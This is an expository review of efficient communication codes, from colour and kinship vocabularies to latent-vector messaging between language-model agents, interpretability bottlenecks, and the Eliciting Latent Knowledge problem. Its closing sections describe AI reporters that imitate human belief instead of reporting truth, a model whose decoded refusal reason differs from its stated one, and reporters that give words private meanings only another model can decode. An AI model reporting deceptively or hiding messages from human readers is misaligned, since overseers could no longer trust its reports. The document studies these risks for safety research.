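A sender can sometimes separate variables even when its goals partly conflict with the receivers' goals. Suppose one receiver needs a particle's mass and another needs its charge, mass and charge are independent, and the sender gains from each receiver separately. If the sender is biased only about the mass, it can report the exact charge and the interval that contains the mass. The code still has one part for each variable, although the part about the mass is no longer sufficient.

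The outcome is different if the sender cares about both estimates. Suppose a dealer has two nuggets, and two buyers are each interested in one of them. The nuggets' weights are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The dealer wants the sum of the buyers' estimates to be as high as possible. If the dealer talks to each buyer privately, neither can believe anything the dealer says about a weight, because the dealer would always claim the highest possible weight.

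But the dealer can credibly announce in public which nugget is heavier. The buyers then estimate the heavier one at 2/3 and the lighter one at 1/3. These estimates sum to 1 whichever nugget the dealer names, so the dealer gains nothing by lying, and each buyer's average squared error falls from 1/12 to 1/18. The announcement compares the two weights, although each buyer needs only one of them. If the dealer and buyers shared a goal and communication carried a penalty, separate messages about each weight would suit the same two tasks better.

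## Observation of human vocabularies

The words that dealers and buyers use come from generations of speakers, some of whom shared goals and some of whom did not. A language is therefore a code with many senders, receivers and purposes, and its speakers can understand it. If the need to communicate with little effort favours understandable categories, existing vocabularies should give listeners nearly as much information as their complexity allows. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on colour terms.

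### Colour terms near the limit

Most of the data come from the World Color Survey, which covers 110 languages of non-industrialised societies. According to *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns*, an average of 24 speakers per language named 330 coloured chips, one at a time.

In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018), Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues compared these vocabularies and English with the limit set by the information bottleneck. In their model, a speaker sees a chip and says a word, and a listener tries to work out which colour the speaker has in mind. Perception is slightly blurred, so the model represents each chip as a bell curve over similar colours in CIELAB, a three-dimensional map on which the distance between nearby colours roughly matches how different they look.

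Complexity is the number of bits the word carries about the speaker's blurred impression, and accuracy is the number of bits it carries about the colour itself. A language with one word for everything scores zero on both. A language with a separate name for each of the 330 chips would have a complexity of log₂ 330 ≈ 8.4 bits if speakers needed to name all the chips equally often.

Suppose that four shades, A, B, C and D, are equally common, and that people can barely tell A from B, or C from D. A vocabulary with one word for A and B and another for C and D has a complexity of 1 bit and an accuracy of 1 bit. If one word covers A and C and the other covers B and D, the complexity is still 1 bit but the accuracy is close to zero, because either word leaves the listener almost as unsure as before. Similar colours are grouped together because accuracy is measured on a map of human perception,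 since a limit on bits alone does not favour that grouping. The modeller therefore supplies much of what makes the categories readable.

The real vocabularies fell short of the limit by 0.18 bits on average. They lay on the steep part of the curve, where another bit of complexity would add about 0.97 bits of accuracy. Like real languages, the best codes had soft boundaries, with some colours that no single name clearly dominated.

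One prediction, the order in which color categories appear, does not match the simplest real vocabularies. As the allowed complexity rises, the best code gains a yellow category first, then black, white and red, whereas these vocabularies have black, white and red but no dominant yellow. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that these languages may be reasonably efficient without being optimal.

One weakness in the data is that the survey's field workers were supposed to encourage short names but did not do so equally in every language. English data from a better-controlled study gave similar results with all colour terms and with only the main ones, which suggests that the uneven instructions had little effect on the results.

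### Comparison with invented vocabularies

To test whether any sensible vocabulary would be equally close to the limit, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 variants of each language's color vocabulary by shifting its whole pattern of names along the hues, so that the word for red might cover orange instead. In 93% of languages, the real vocabulary was more efficient than all its variants.

This result depends on perception. If speakers need all chips equally often, sliding the names leaves the complexity unchanged, because each word still covers the same number of chips. The real languages' advantage must then come from accuracy, which differs because the chips are unevenly spaced on the perceptual map. Under this assumption of equal need, 98% of the languages were more efficient than all their variants. The test therefore shows that colour terms fit human colour vision, which could happen without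 any pressure to communicate.

A second comparison used 1,800 random vocabularies of 3 to 20 words. Each word was centred on a randomly chosen chip and covered a randomly stretched region around it. The table compares the random and real vocabularies under different assumptions about how often speakers need each colour. Mismatch with the nearest optimal vocabulary is scored from 0 (the same categories) to 1 (unrelated categories).

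| Assumed need | Vocabularies | Efficiency loss (bits) | Mismatch, all responses | Mismatch, commonest name per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| estimated from naming data | real | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| estimated from naming data | random | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| equal for all chips | real | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| equal for all chips | random | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| estimated from photographs | real | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

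Real vocabularies are more efficient than random ones, but not by much. When all chips are needed equally often, the most common names in the random vocabularies match the optimal categories slightly better than those in the real vocabularies do. A vocabulary can evidently be close to the limit of efficiency even if its categories differ considerably from the optimal ones.

The close match in the first row depends on an estimate of need that comes from the naming data. For each language, Zaslavsky and colleagues found the frequencies of need that would make its words as informative as possible about the chips, then averaged these frequencies across languages. They tested the model on languages left out of the average, which guards against overfitting. They also point out that choosing frequencies this way makes each language as complex as possible, whereas efficiency favours low complexity.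 Still, the estimate is not an independent measurement of what people need to talk about. With the estimate based on photographs, which is independent of the naming data, the match was about as poor as with equal need. They suspect that the photographs give too little weight to black and white.

Another possible objection is that the perceptual map already reflects the colour words of the people whose judgements helped to create it. Zaslavsky and colleagues reply that the same map works for very different languages, which would be unlikely if it were strongly biased towards one of them. They got similar results with another standard map, CIELUV, although red then appeared much earlier in the sequence of categories.

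Other evidence suggests that some colour categories come before words. Zaslavsky and colleagues cite a study in which infants who could not yet speak distinguished colour categories resembling those common in the survey. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* describes colour categories in a network trained without a communication partner. A follow-up to the 2018 study, *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018), credits both influences in its title.

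### Kinship terms

In 2012, Charles Kemp and Terry Regier tested a similar trade-off on words for relatives, using records of 487 languages and family trees with 56 relatives in total. They measured a word's imprecision by how many more bits a listener needs to identify the relative after hearing it. A listener who hears "grandmother" needs one more bit if the speaker is equally likely to mean either grandmother.

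The study measured the complexity of a language's kinship terms by the smallest number of rules needed to define them all from basic concepts such as "parent" and "female". One rule defines a mother as a female parent, and another defines a grandmother as a parent's mother. English needs 15 rules. Northern Paiute, an Indigenous language of the western United States, needs 24 but identifies relatives more precisely.

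There are about 10⁵⁵ ways to divide the 56 relatives into categories. Most of the recorded systems lay near the best achievable trade-off, where a system can become simpler only by becoming less informative. Swapping terms between groups of relatives usually made a system worse and rarely improved it.

Measuring a category's complexity by the number of rules needed to define it favours readable categories more directly than measuring it in bits. A word for an arbitrary set of relatives, such as one aunt, one grandson and one brother, might carry no more bits than "grandparent", but its definition would take more rules because Kemp and Regier chose basic concepts that people already use to describe families. Their result supports the idea that vocabularies are simple when described with human concepts, but it does not explain where those concepts come from.

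Kemp and Regier used English and German texts to estimate how often people mention each relative, then applied the same frequencies to every language. Grandparents come up more often than grandchildren in these texts, so the model favours more precise words for grandparents. Linguists had already observed this pattern, but the explanation holds only if speakers of the other languages have a similar need to mention each relative.

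In a commentary published with the study, Levinson (2012) objected that social functions and descent from earlier cultures also shape kinship systems. A society's marriage rules may require a distinction that would otherwise be inefficient, and related languages may share a system because they inherited it. Kemp and Regier accepted in their paper that local patterns of marriage and residence probably matter, and proposed that these patterns determine which of the near-optimal systems a society uses. The anthropologist who compiled the records had tried to leave out closely related languages with similar systems, which reduces the problem of inheritance but does not remove more distant common ancestry.

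*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) also reports near-optimal trade-offs in names for containers. The review *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) lists applications of the information bottleneck to grammatical person, tense, and words such as "this" and "that". Agreement across such different domains makes an accidental fit less likely, but all these studies observe vocabularies after they have formed.

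### Networks that name colours

Simulations also let researchers vary the channel. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of networks on the survey's 330 chips. The sender saw a chip and sent one of 1,024 words, and the receiver had to pick that chip out of two. The researchers rewarded only correct choices and did not penalise complexity.

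In the 60 successful runs, the networks' vocabularies were about as close to the limit as human ones. Their complexity ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, also within the human range. When the two colours in a pair had to be at least the median distance apart, the most successful networks were right 98.8% of the time with a complexity of 2.68 bits. Among vocabularies built with a clustering program, the simplest that never failed needed 3.75 bits. The networks therefore used simpler codes even though more complex ones would have earned a higher reward.

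Chaabouni and colleagues then made the symbols less discrete during training. The codes became more complex, and with the smoothest symbols they also became less efficient. This is causal evidence that a discrete channel can keep a vocabulary simple, which fits the earlier finding that agents tend to send little more than their task requires.

The networks received each colour as its coordinates on the CIELAB map, and distances on the same map determined which colours could form a pair. Human colour vision was therefore part of the experiment, so the researchers go too far when they conclude that efficient colour categories do not depend on constraints specific to human biology. A better test would be to give the networks a different perceptual map and check whether their categories changed.

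Other simulations reached similar results but share some of these assumptions. Chaabouni and colleagues describe *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* as converging evidence because its receiver had to reconstruct the colour instead of choosing from a pair. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* took its colour map, frequencies of need and perceptual noise from Zaslavsky and colleagues, so agreement with the 2018 results does little to test those choices.

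### Efficiency without a listener

Efficient vocabularies could also come from the way people learn words. In iterated learning, one person learns part of a vocabulary and then names everything, and the next person learns from a sample of those names. Patterns that are hard to learn tend to disappear. Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, describe a dispute over whether learners favour systems that are both simple and informative, or just simple ones. If learners favour only simplicity, the pressure to be informative must come from use.

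*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2024) tested the alternatives with neural networks. Networks that combined iterated learning with communication converged on vocabularies that were efficient and similar to human ones, but neither process alone gave the same result. This suggests that communication contributes something that iterated learning does not, at least for networks that start without a human learner's habits.

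*Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025) describes an experiment in which people learned made-up colour words and passed them on through 13 generations. Each of the 20 chains of learners began with a random vocabulary of two to six words, and no participant had to communicate a colour to anyone. The vocabularies still became more regular, and later analysis found that they ended up close to the information limit. Vocabularies can therefore become nearly efficient in an experiment without communication, although the participants already spoke languages that communication may have shaped.

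Imel and Zaslavsky repeated this experiment with language models. They first asked 39 models to name the survey's chips in English. Many did poorly, though larger models trained to follow instructions did better. They then gave four of the best models made-up words paired with colour coordinates, which were lists of three numbers described only as "features". Each model named all 330 chips, and a sample of its answers became the next generation's examples.

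The random vocabularies approached the limit after about four generations. Only Gemini 2.0 produced vocabularies across the whole range of complexity found in human languages, while the other three models ended up with simpler ones. When Imel and Zaslavsky slid the final vocabularies along the hues, Gemini's became clearly less efficient, but the results for the other models were less conclusive.

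Imel and Zaslavsky infer that the models have a human-like bias towards efficient categories and are not just repeating their training data. But a model could recognise the numbers as colours even without the word "colour". Gemini struggled with pairs of numbers giving the size and angle of a drawn circle, so they had to show it pictures instead. They suggest that online text teaches a model what colour coordinates look like but not what the circle coordinates mean. If so, knowledge from human text probably helped with the colour task too. They say that the origin of the bias is unclear and that future experiments should add communication.

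### One average speaker and one kind of listener

The colour model averages the answers of all the speakers of a language to make one representative speaker. If half of them always call a chip blue and the other half always call it green, the representative speaker seems to choose between the two words at random. A soft boundary in the data may therefore reflect disagreement between people who are each quite consistent.

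Such disagreement can be large. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* studied speakers of Hadzane, the language of the Hadza, using 23 coloured tiles. The average participant named only 11.7 of them, and a tile received about eight different names across the group. Each participant had only some of the colour categories common in other languages, and which ones they had varied from person to person. So even if a group's average vocabulary is efficient, it might be one that no individual uses.

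The listeners in the model also all have the same task, to recover the colour the speaker has in mind. None needs only the hue or only the lightness, and the model has no penalty for each piece of information a listener receives. So even a perfect fit would not show that listeners with different tasks cause a code to separate its variables.

Ordinary words often combine several variables. "Pink" describes both a hue and a lightness, and "mother" describes both a relative's generation and her sex. A listener who needs to know only the relative's sex also learns her generation.

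## Measurements on language-model agents

An agent here is a language model with a role, such as planner or critic, that exchanges messages with other models. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so these agents share a readable vocabulary from the start. Developers now want to replace some of these words with something faster, which shows what happens to a readable code when efficiency is the goal.

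### Text or internal vectors

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a hidden state, a vector of up to several thousand numbers, and the last layer's hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token. In the text channel, the sender picks tokens one at a time and the receiver converts them into its own vectors. In latent communication, the sender sends the receiver its hidden states or similar internal vectors directly.

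Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of 18 such methods, explains why developers want agents to exchange hidden states instead of text. A token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has room for more than 40,000. The hidden state can also hold the alternatives the sender considered and how likely each one was, which are lost once it picks a token. Text is also slow, because the sender has to generate it one token at a time and the receiver has to process it all again, including the many words that only keep the sentences fluent.

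The 40,000 bits are storage space, though. A model computes its hidden state from the text it has processed, so after 500 tokens the state can hold at most 500 × 17 = 8,500 bits about that text, and far fewer if the text is predictable. Liu points out that passing vectors saves time only if the computation it avoids takes longer than transferring the vectors, adapting them to the receiver and inserting them. The survey warns against comparing speed claims across papers because they use different models, hardware and baselines.

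The main loss is readability. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the individual numbers in such vectors don't correspond straightforwardly to human concepts. A person can check a written plan for mistakes, but needs extra tools to learn anything about a plan made of vectors. The channel also requires access to a model's internal states, which companies that sell models over the internet usually withhold.

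### Shortening a message made of vectors

In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a pair of agents on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. The sender writes a plan, and their method, Interlat, passes on the last-layer hidden state for each token of the plan instead of the token itself. A small trained network adapts these vectors for the receiver, which has 20 steps to finish the task. Training pushes the receiver to act correctly, to react differently to a message from another task, and to make predictions close to those it would make from the written plan.

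A full message is about 440 vectors long. Du and colleagues then froze the receiver and trained the sender to produce much shorter messages. The table shows success rates for a receiver with 7 billion parameters.

| Message | Familiar tasks (%) | New tasks (%) | Time to produce (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| full length | 70.5 | 65.4 | 9.19 |
| 128 vectors | 68.1 | 62.9 | 2.25 |
| 32 vectors | 66.9 | 61.9 | 0.60 |
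| 8 vectors | 66.4 | 60.5 | 0.20 |
| written plan | 64.3 | 62.4 | not given |
| no message | 62.1 | 62.2 | not given |

On familiar tasks, messages compressed to eight vectors keep about half of the full message's advantage over no message. On new tasks, they do about as well as no message. The bottleneck seems to have kept information that helps with the training tasks and dropped what would help with others, as one would expect if training didn't require it.

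The paper's headline claim is a 24-fold speed-up, from 9.19 seconds for a full-length message to 0.39 seconds for eight vectors from a sender without compression training. Both messages consist of vectors, so this figure does not measure how much faster the method is than text.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the content of the message. Du and colleagues replaced the vectors with random ones that had matching averages and correlations. With the 7-billion-parameter receiver, success on new tasks was 64.9% with the random vectors and 65.4% with the originals. With two other receivers, it fell by 6 and 23 percentage points, so those two did depend on something more specific than averages and correlations.

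### Keeping the conclusion in words

A hybrid channel is meant to save time while keeping part of each message readable. In *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each message has six vectors followed by a short written answer. The training examples determine this split by pairing each question with a long explanation and a brief conclusion, and the model learns to write only the conclusion. To give the vectors some content, training takes the model's internal activity just before the answer, after it has produced the vectors, and pulls it towards the activity at the same point after the model has written out the explanation.

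Mou and colleagues tested this on debates in which three agents answer the same question, read each other's messages and answer again. They compared it with two alternatives trained on the same data: agents that use only text, and agents that use only vectors until the final round. They averaged the results over eight sets of questions.

| Channel | Accuracy per agent (%) | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
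|---|---|---|---|
| text | 58.4 | 505 | 5.47 |
| vectors until the final round | 56.2 | 57 | 0.70 |
| six vectors and a short answer | 57.8 | 72 | 1.47 |

The hybrid agents were nearly as accurate as those that used text, and they used about a seventh as many tokens. Removing the written answers from the hybrid agents' first-round messages lowered accuracy to 50.3%. The words therefore helped the agents and not only people reading the messages, although these agents had trained with both channels and may have been unprepared for messages without words.

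It is harder to judge how much the vectors contributed. Adding a moderate amount of noise to them hardly affected accuracy. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the written answers, but the same result would appear if the receivers made little use of the vectors. The number of vectors was always six, so the experiment does not show how accuracy or readability changes as the channel narrows. All the models had only 1 to 3 billion parameters.

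### Clusters are not variables

Both groups plotted the vectors on their first two principal components as evidence that the vectors carry meaning. In the plots of Du and colleagues, messages about different types of task occupy different regions. Mou and colleagues plotted 180 vectors from each of five question sets, and each set formed its own cluster. The first two components accounted for 70.5% of the variance.

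Such a plot shows that the vectors contain information about the type of task, but identifying which of five question sets a vector came from takes only log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. An observer who had read the question would already know which set it was from. A message containing only the name of the question set would produce even cleaner clusters but would be useless to the receiver.

The clusters also can't show what any single number in the message means, because a rotation would change the numbers but leave the clusters looking the same. To show that a number is legible, a researcher would have to vary one feature of the question at a time, such as the object to be found, and see which numbers change. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that their latent channel "remains opaque" and that decoding it is still very difficult.

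### Recovering thoughts that agents already have

Another approach looks for separate variables inside the hidden states before any message passes between the agents. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, assume that the hidden states of all the agents come from a common list of underlying variables, which they call thoughts. If Z is the list of thoughts and H is the agents' states joined into one long vector, the model is

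H = f(Z),

where the function f is unknown. In their example, two agents have to choose how to get to the airport. The first cares about luggage and speed and picks the car, while the second cares about speed and punctuality and picks the train. Speed is a shared thought, and luggage and punctuality are private ones.

The theorems ask when an observer who sees only H can recover Z. They rely on three main assumptions:

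- The function f is smooth and invertible, so the agents' states lose no information about the thoughts.
- The influence of the thoughts on each number in the states varies enough from case to case to reveal which thoughts that number depends on.
- The learned model reproduces the distribution of the states with as few connections as possible, where a connection means that a thought affects a number in some agent's state.

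The third assumption serves the same purpose as the limit on latent variables per task in the theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues, but it applies to agents instead of tasks. Unlike their theorem, this one does not require correct answers or linear relationships.

The guarantees apply to pairs of agents and do not fix the order of the thoughts. Under the first theorem, the thoughts a pair shares can be recovered unmixed with thoughts that only one of them has. Under the second, one agent's private thoughts can be recovered unmixed with the other agent's thoughts. Under the third, the pattern of connections can be recovered, which shows which agents hold which thoughts.

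The second guarantee seems too strong. Suppose the learned model keeps luggage and speed but replaces punctuality with the sum of speed and punctuality. The second agent's state still depends on two variables, and the first agent's state is unaffected, so the number of connections need not change. But recovering punctuality now requires both of the second agent's variables. This is the case {x, y}, {x, z} from the theory of sparse tasks. The sparsity condition excludes this mixture only if some number in the second agent's state depends on punctuality and not on speed.

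Even without this problem, the theorems separate groups of thoughts, not always individual ones. If two thoughts, such as speed and a dislike of waiting, belong to exactly the same agents, they may stay mixed. Zheng and colleagues say they do not aim to recover every variable. Comparing more pairs of agents can divide the thoughts into smaller groups.

One test of the theory used artificial data with known thoughts and an autoencoder that reconstructs H with a penalty on the total size of the connections. With two agents, it separated the shared thoughts from the private ones, while the same autoencoder without the penalty failed. The penalty was the only difference between the two, so sparsity produced the separation. In larger systems, with up to 1,024 variables, the penalized autoencoder recovered most thoughts well enough to pass the usual threshold for disentanglement.

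The practical method, ThoughtComm, applies such an autoencoder to language models that debate a problem. Before each new round, it extracts the thoughts from every agent's hidden state after its latest answer. It then groups the thoughts by how many agents hold them and gives each group its own weight. Another small network turns the result into a few vectors placed before each agent's next prompt. The agents also continue to exchange text.

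Under these rules, an agent receives only thoughts that already affect its own state. In the airport example, the second agent would receive speed and punctuality with different weights, but not luggage, the thought it lacks. An agent can learn from the vectors how widely the others share its thoughts, but it can learn about their private thoughts only from the text.

The tests used two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and the easier GSM8K, with three agents and two rounds. The table compares the percentage of correct answers from ThoughtComm, a single model, and a debate between models fine-tuned (given extra training) for the purpose.

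| Model | MATH, single | MATH, fine-tuned debate | MATH, ThoughtComm | GSM8K, single | GSM8K, fine-tuned debate | GSM8K, ThoughtComm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6B | 45.8 | 71.2 | 85.0 | 58.2 | 70.8 | 75.8 |
| Qwen 3, 1.7B | 43.6 | 75.8 | 93.0 | 67.4 | 84.2 | 85.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 63.8 | 60.2 | 74.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 36.2 | 39.7 | 45.6 | 60.8 | 69.2 | 68.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 42.6 | 72.4 | 82.8 | 65.6 | 76.8 | 80.8 |

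The improvement has two exceptions, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as consistent. The Llama model was slightly less accurate than the fine-tuned debate on GSM8K, and the DeepSeek agents agreed with each other less often on MATH. Several of the differences on GSM8K are also within the margin of error for 500 problems.

The large gains on MATH are surprising because neither added network learns from correct answers. The autoencoder learns to rebuild hidden states, and the other network learns to keep the agent's next sentence natural and close to what the agent would otherwise have written. The main comparison does not include vectors from an autoencoder without the sparsity penalty, so it cannot show that recovering separate thoughts caused the gains. Varying the number of added vectors from one to 16 changed the results by less than five percent.

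ThoughtComm also tests a different claim from the one about limited communication. Training pushes Poulsen Nautrup's encoder to form its variables because they let the decoders do their tasks at the lowest penalty. The agents in ThoughtComm already have their hidden states, which no such penalty shaped, and the autoencoder is used afterwards to find a sparse description of them. Any separate variables it finds were therefore there before the channel was limited. The benchmarks measure accuracy and agreement, not whether a person could say what any of the recovered thoughts means.

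### Words as the bottleneck

Some researchers put a bottleneck on a model's internal activity so that people can read it. The most direct way is to force the information through text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models as a pair. The first receives one hidden state from a target model and writes a description of it. The second reads the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training minimises

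E‖h − R(z)‖²,

where h is the hidden state, z is the description, R is the second model and E is the average over many hidden states and descriptions.

This has the form of an ordinary autoencoder with words in the middle, and it has one decoder with one task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the objective does not require the description to be readable or even related in meaning to the hidden state. Any private code that the second model could decode would satisfy it equally well. The descriptions are readable because both models begin as copies of the target model and are first trained on summaries of the text that led to each hidden state. Without this training, the first model writes nonsense. A penalty then discourages the first model from drifting from that starting point.

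After the training on summaries, the rebuilt states accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance in the originals. Joint training raised this to between 60% and 80%. The descriptions also became more informative, according to the researchers' tests on three versions of Anthropic's Claude model. At least a fifth of the variance is still missing, and the missing part could be important even when the average is good.

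In one case study, researchers tested a description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, rebuilt a hidden state from each version, and added the difference to the model's own state. About half of the time, the model then ended the couplet differently, most often with "mouse" or "house". The description therefore captured something that influenced the next line, though the edit was not precise enough to work every time.

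The descriptions also contain false statements. The description of a text about a historical dynasty, for example, may name a king who isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that claims repeated over neighbouring tokens are more reliable. A readable description can therefore mislead its reader, which is separate from the concern that readable text may carry other content.

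### A short list of concepts

The setup in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to Poulsen Nautrup's arrangement. An encoder compares the activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a learned dictionary of 32,768 directions, called concepts. For each token, it keeps the 16 concepts with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A decoder, which is an adapted copy of the model, receives only these concepts and a question about the model's behaviour. As in Poulsen Nautrup's network, the encoder does not receive the question.

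The encoder and decoder first train together on web text. The encoder processes 16 tokens from the middle of a passage, and the decoder predicts the next 16. The question is the part of the continuation that the decoder has already seen, and the answer is the next token.

The list is short, but it can carry many bits. There are about 2¹⁹⁶ ways to choose 16 concepts out of 32,768, so the choice alone can carry about 196 bits per token, before counting the strength of each concept. The token itself carries at most about 17 bits, so a shortage of bits cannot be what makes the concepts readable. The limit is on the number of active concepts, which, unlike the number of bits, depends on the coordinates.

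The choice of concepts changes with every token, whereas the choice of variables in Poulsen Nautrup's filters is fixed. The choice of concepts makes up most of the message and is the part a person can read, because each concept is described in words.

Huang and colleagues measure readability in two ways. First, a language model describes a concept from the passages that activate it most, and another model uses only that description to predict where the concept will be active in new passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, averaged over 400 randomly chosen concepts. Second, they measure coverage by testing, for each of many facts about a user, such as marital status, how well the single best concept can tell two groups of users apart.

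Both scores rose with more training data and began to level off at about 100 million tokens, but only after the researchers had dealt with unused concepts. In one run, nearly a third of the dictionary became inactive, until an extra loss term brought most of it back.

With fewer than 36 million tokens of training, the concepts learned by predicting text were more readable than those from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild the model's activity. With more data, sparse autoencoders that kept 50 features per token overtook them. Allowing more concepts did not help the prediction method. Sparse autoencoders trained to preserve the model's predictions levelled off in the same way, which suggests that the training goal is responsible. Predicting text may need relatively few concepts, and once the encoder has found those, there is little pressure to improve the rest. A code that keeps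 only what the task requires can therefore end up less readable than one trained to keep everything.

The correlation score also tests only when a concept is active, not what raising its activity would change. Mueller and colleagues found that this difference matters in sparse autoencoders.

An example from the paper shows that a concept can also have a clear label without a clear meaning. The model had to infer a user's gender from a medical question and some background information. The active concepts included words such as "she" and "girl" for a female user, and the names "Jeff" and "Luis" for a male user. Both descriptions are easy to understand, but a person would have to guess that the names stand for "male" in this context.

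The short list of active concepts makes some of the decoder's answers easier to check. When the model refuses a harmful request, the stated reason is typically the user's safety, but the decoder's answer is legal liability. Huang and colleagues looked up the active concepts and found several about liability. They treat this as a lead, not proof, because an active concept may not have caused the refusal.

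In the final stage, the decoder was trained on questions about 78 facts that the model might assume about a user, then tested on two others, gender and age. With enough training data, it matched a decoder that could read the model's full activity. A decoder attached to a ready-made sparse autoencoder did poorly, so training the encoder and decoder together mattered.

These 78 kinds of question cannot have separated the concepts, although they resemble the different tasks that the theory requires. The encoder is frozen by the time the decoder learns to answer them, and a single decoder reads the whole list whatever the question. None of the studies described here both trains several decoders with different tasks on one shared code and penalises each concept or number that a decoder receives. Interlat has one receiver, and its three-agent tests add a second sender. HyLaT's agents sometimes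 train on different parts of a problem, but each receives every message in full. ThoughtComm's agents all answer the same question. The dictionary of concepts would allow a test that meets both conditions, provided the encoder kept learning while the decoders did. For example, one decoder could answer only questions about the user and another only questions about the topic.

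## Arguments for using a bottleneck to read what a model knows

A readable list of concepts or a written description is most valuable when a model has worked out something that the people checking it have missed. But in those cases nobody can supply the right answer for training. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report what it knows in such cases.

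### The diamond in the vault

In their example, an AI system protects a diamond by operating the devices in a vault. A network called the predictor takes the camera's recent video and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system looks for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions are too complicated for people to follow, and a thief could tamper with the camera so that it shows a safe diamond. If the predictor gets the video right because it accounts for the tampering, its internal activity must somehow reflect the tampering.

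Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions in ordinary language. Training could produce either of two very different reporters. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and reports its location. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

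| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it openly | empty pedestal | no | no |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | diamond | no | yes |

People can confidently label only the cases in the first two rows. The reporters give the same answers on those cases, so they have the same loss. If the labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies the mistakes.

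Better labels help only up to a point. A person who planned the tampering can label cases that would fool an observer, and AI assistants could teach people to recognise more kinds of tampering. But the reporter could then simulate a better-informed person and would still miss any tampering that this person could not understand. Christiano and colleagues conclude that training must also favour the direct translator in a way that does not depend on labels.

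They reject a training method if they find one plausible scenario in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method is not guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail.

### Making the answers useful to a second model

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and received 197 proposals. Some proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a direct translator distinguishes a real diamond from a faked video and a human simulator does not. According to the center's *ELK prize results*, this fails because a reporter could pick at random among the possibilities that the video leaves open, so that its answers would vary without giving people any information.

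A family of prize-winning proposals rewards a reporter for giving answers that a second, auxiliary model can use. Most often, the auxiliary model has to guess the predictor's internal activity from the answers, but in other versions it predicts future observations or defends the sensors. The Alignment Research Center finds the idea most plausible when the auxiliary model has limited computing power, because such a model cannot easily extract anything from answers chosen at random.

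One version builds the bottleneck into the prediction itself, so that everything the system understands has to pass through human concepts:

1. The reporter observes the situation and answers questions about it in ordinary language.
2. A second model has to predict the rest of the video. It can question the reporter but receives no other information about the situation.
3. Both models learn from the prediction error, and the reporter also learns from answers that people have labelled.
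4. In some training cases, the prediction depends on a fact that people would miss. A reporter that imitates human belief leaves this fact out, so the prediction gets worse.

Suppose that in 10% of training cases a thief has taken the diamond and put up a screen showing a picture of it. People cannot tell that the diamond is gone, but the screen always falls before the video ends. If the reporter translates directly, the second model can predict whether the pedestal will be empty. A human simulator gives the same answers with or without a theft, so the second model can do no better than assign a 10% chance to an empty pedestal. Its average loss is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits higher than with direct translation.

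If the screen never falls, and the theft affects nothing else that the second model has to predict, the difference is zero. Predicting video therefore favours honest answers only about facts that eventually become visible. Guessing the predictor's internal activity avoids this problem, because that activity can reflect a theft that no camera shows. But the activity also contains many details that people have no words for, so the second model needs information that ordinary answers cannot convey.

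The choice of second model matters too. If the reporter had to help a person predict the video, a human simulator would do better than a direct translator, because it can look at the predicted video first and then describe a world in which the person's expectations lead to the right prediction. Another proposal lets the predictor hand over part of its work to an AI system that reasons with human concepts, in the hope that the predictor will have to describe the situation honestly to get useful help. The Alignment Research Center objects that the predictor could instead describe a fictional situation in which the helper happens to carry out a calculation the predictor needs.

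### Words with private meanings

The main objection to auxiliary models is that the two networks can give human words private meanings. Training rewards the reporter for informing the second model, not for informing a person who reads the answers. The reporter could therefore add information that only the second model can decode, or give false answers that the second model has learned to interpret correctly. Human labels prevent this only where people know the right answer.

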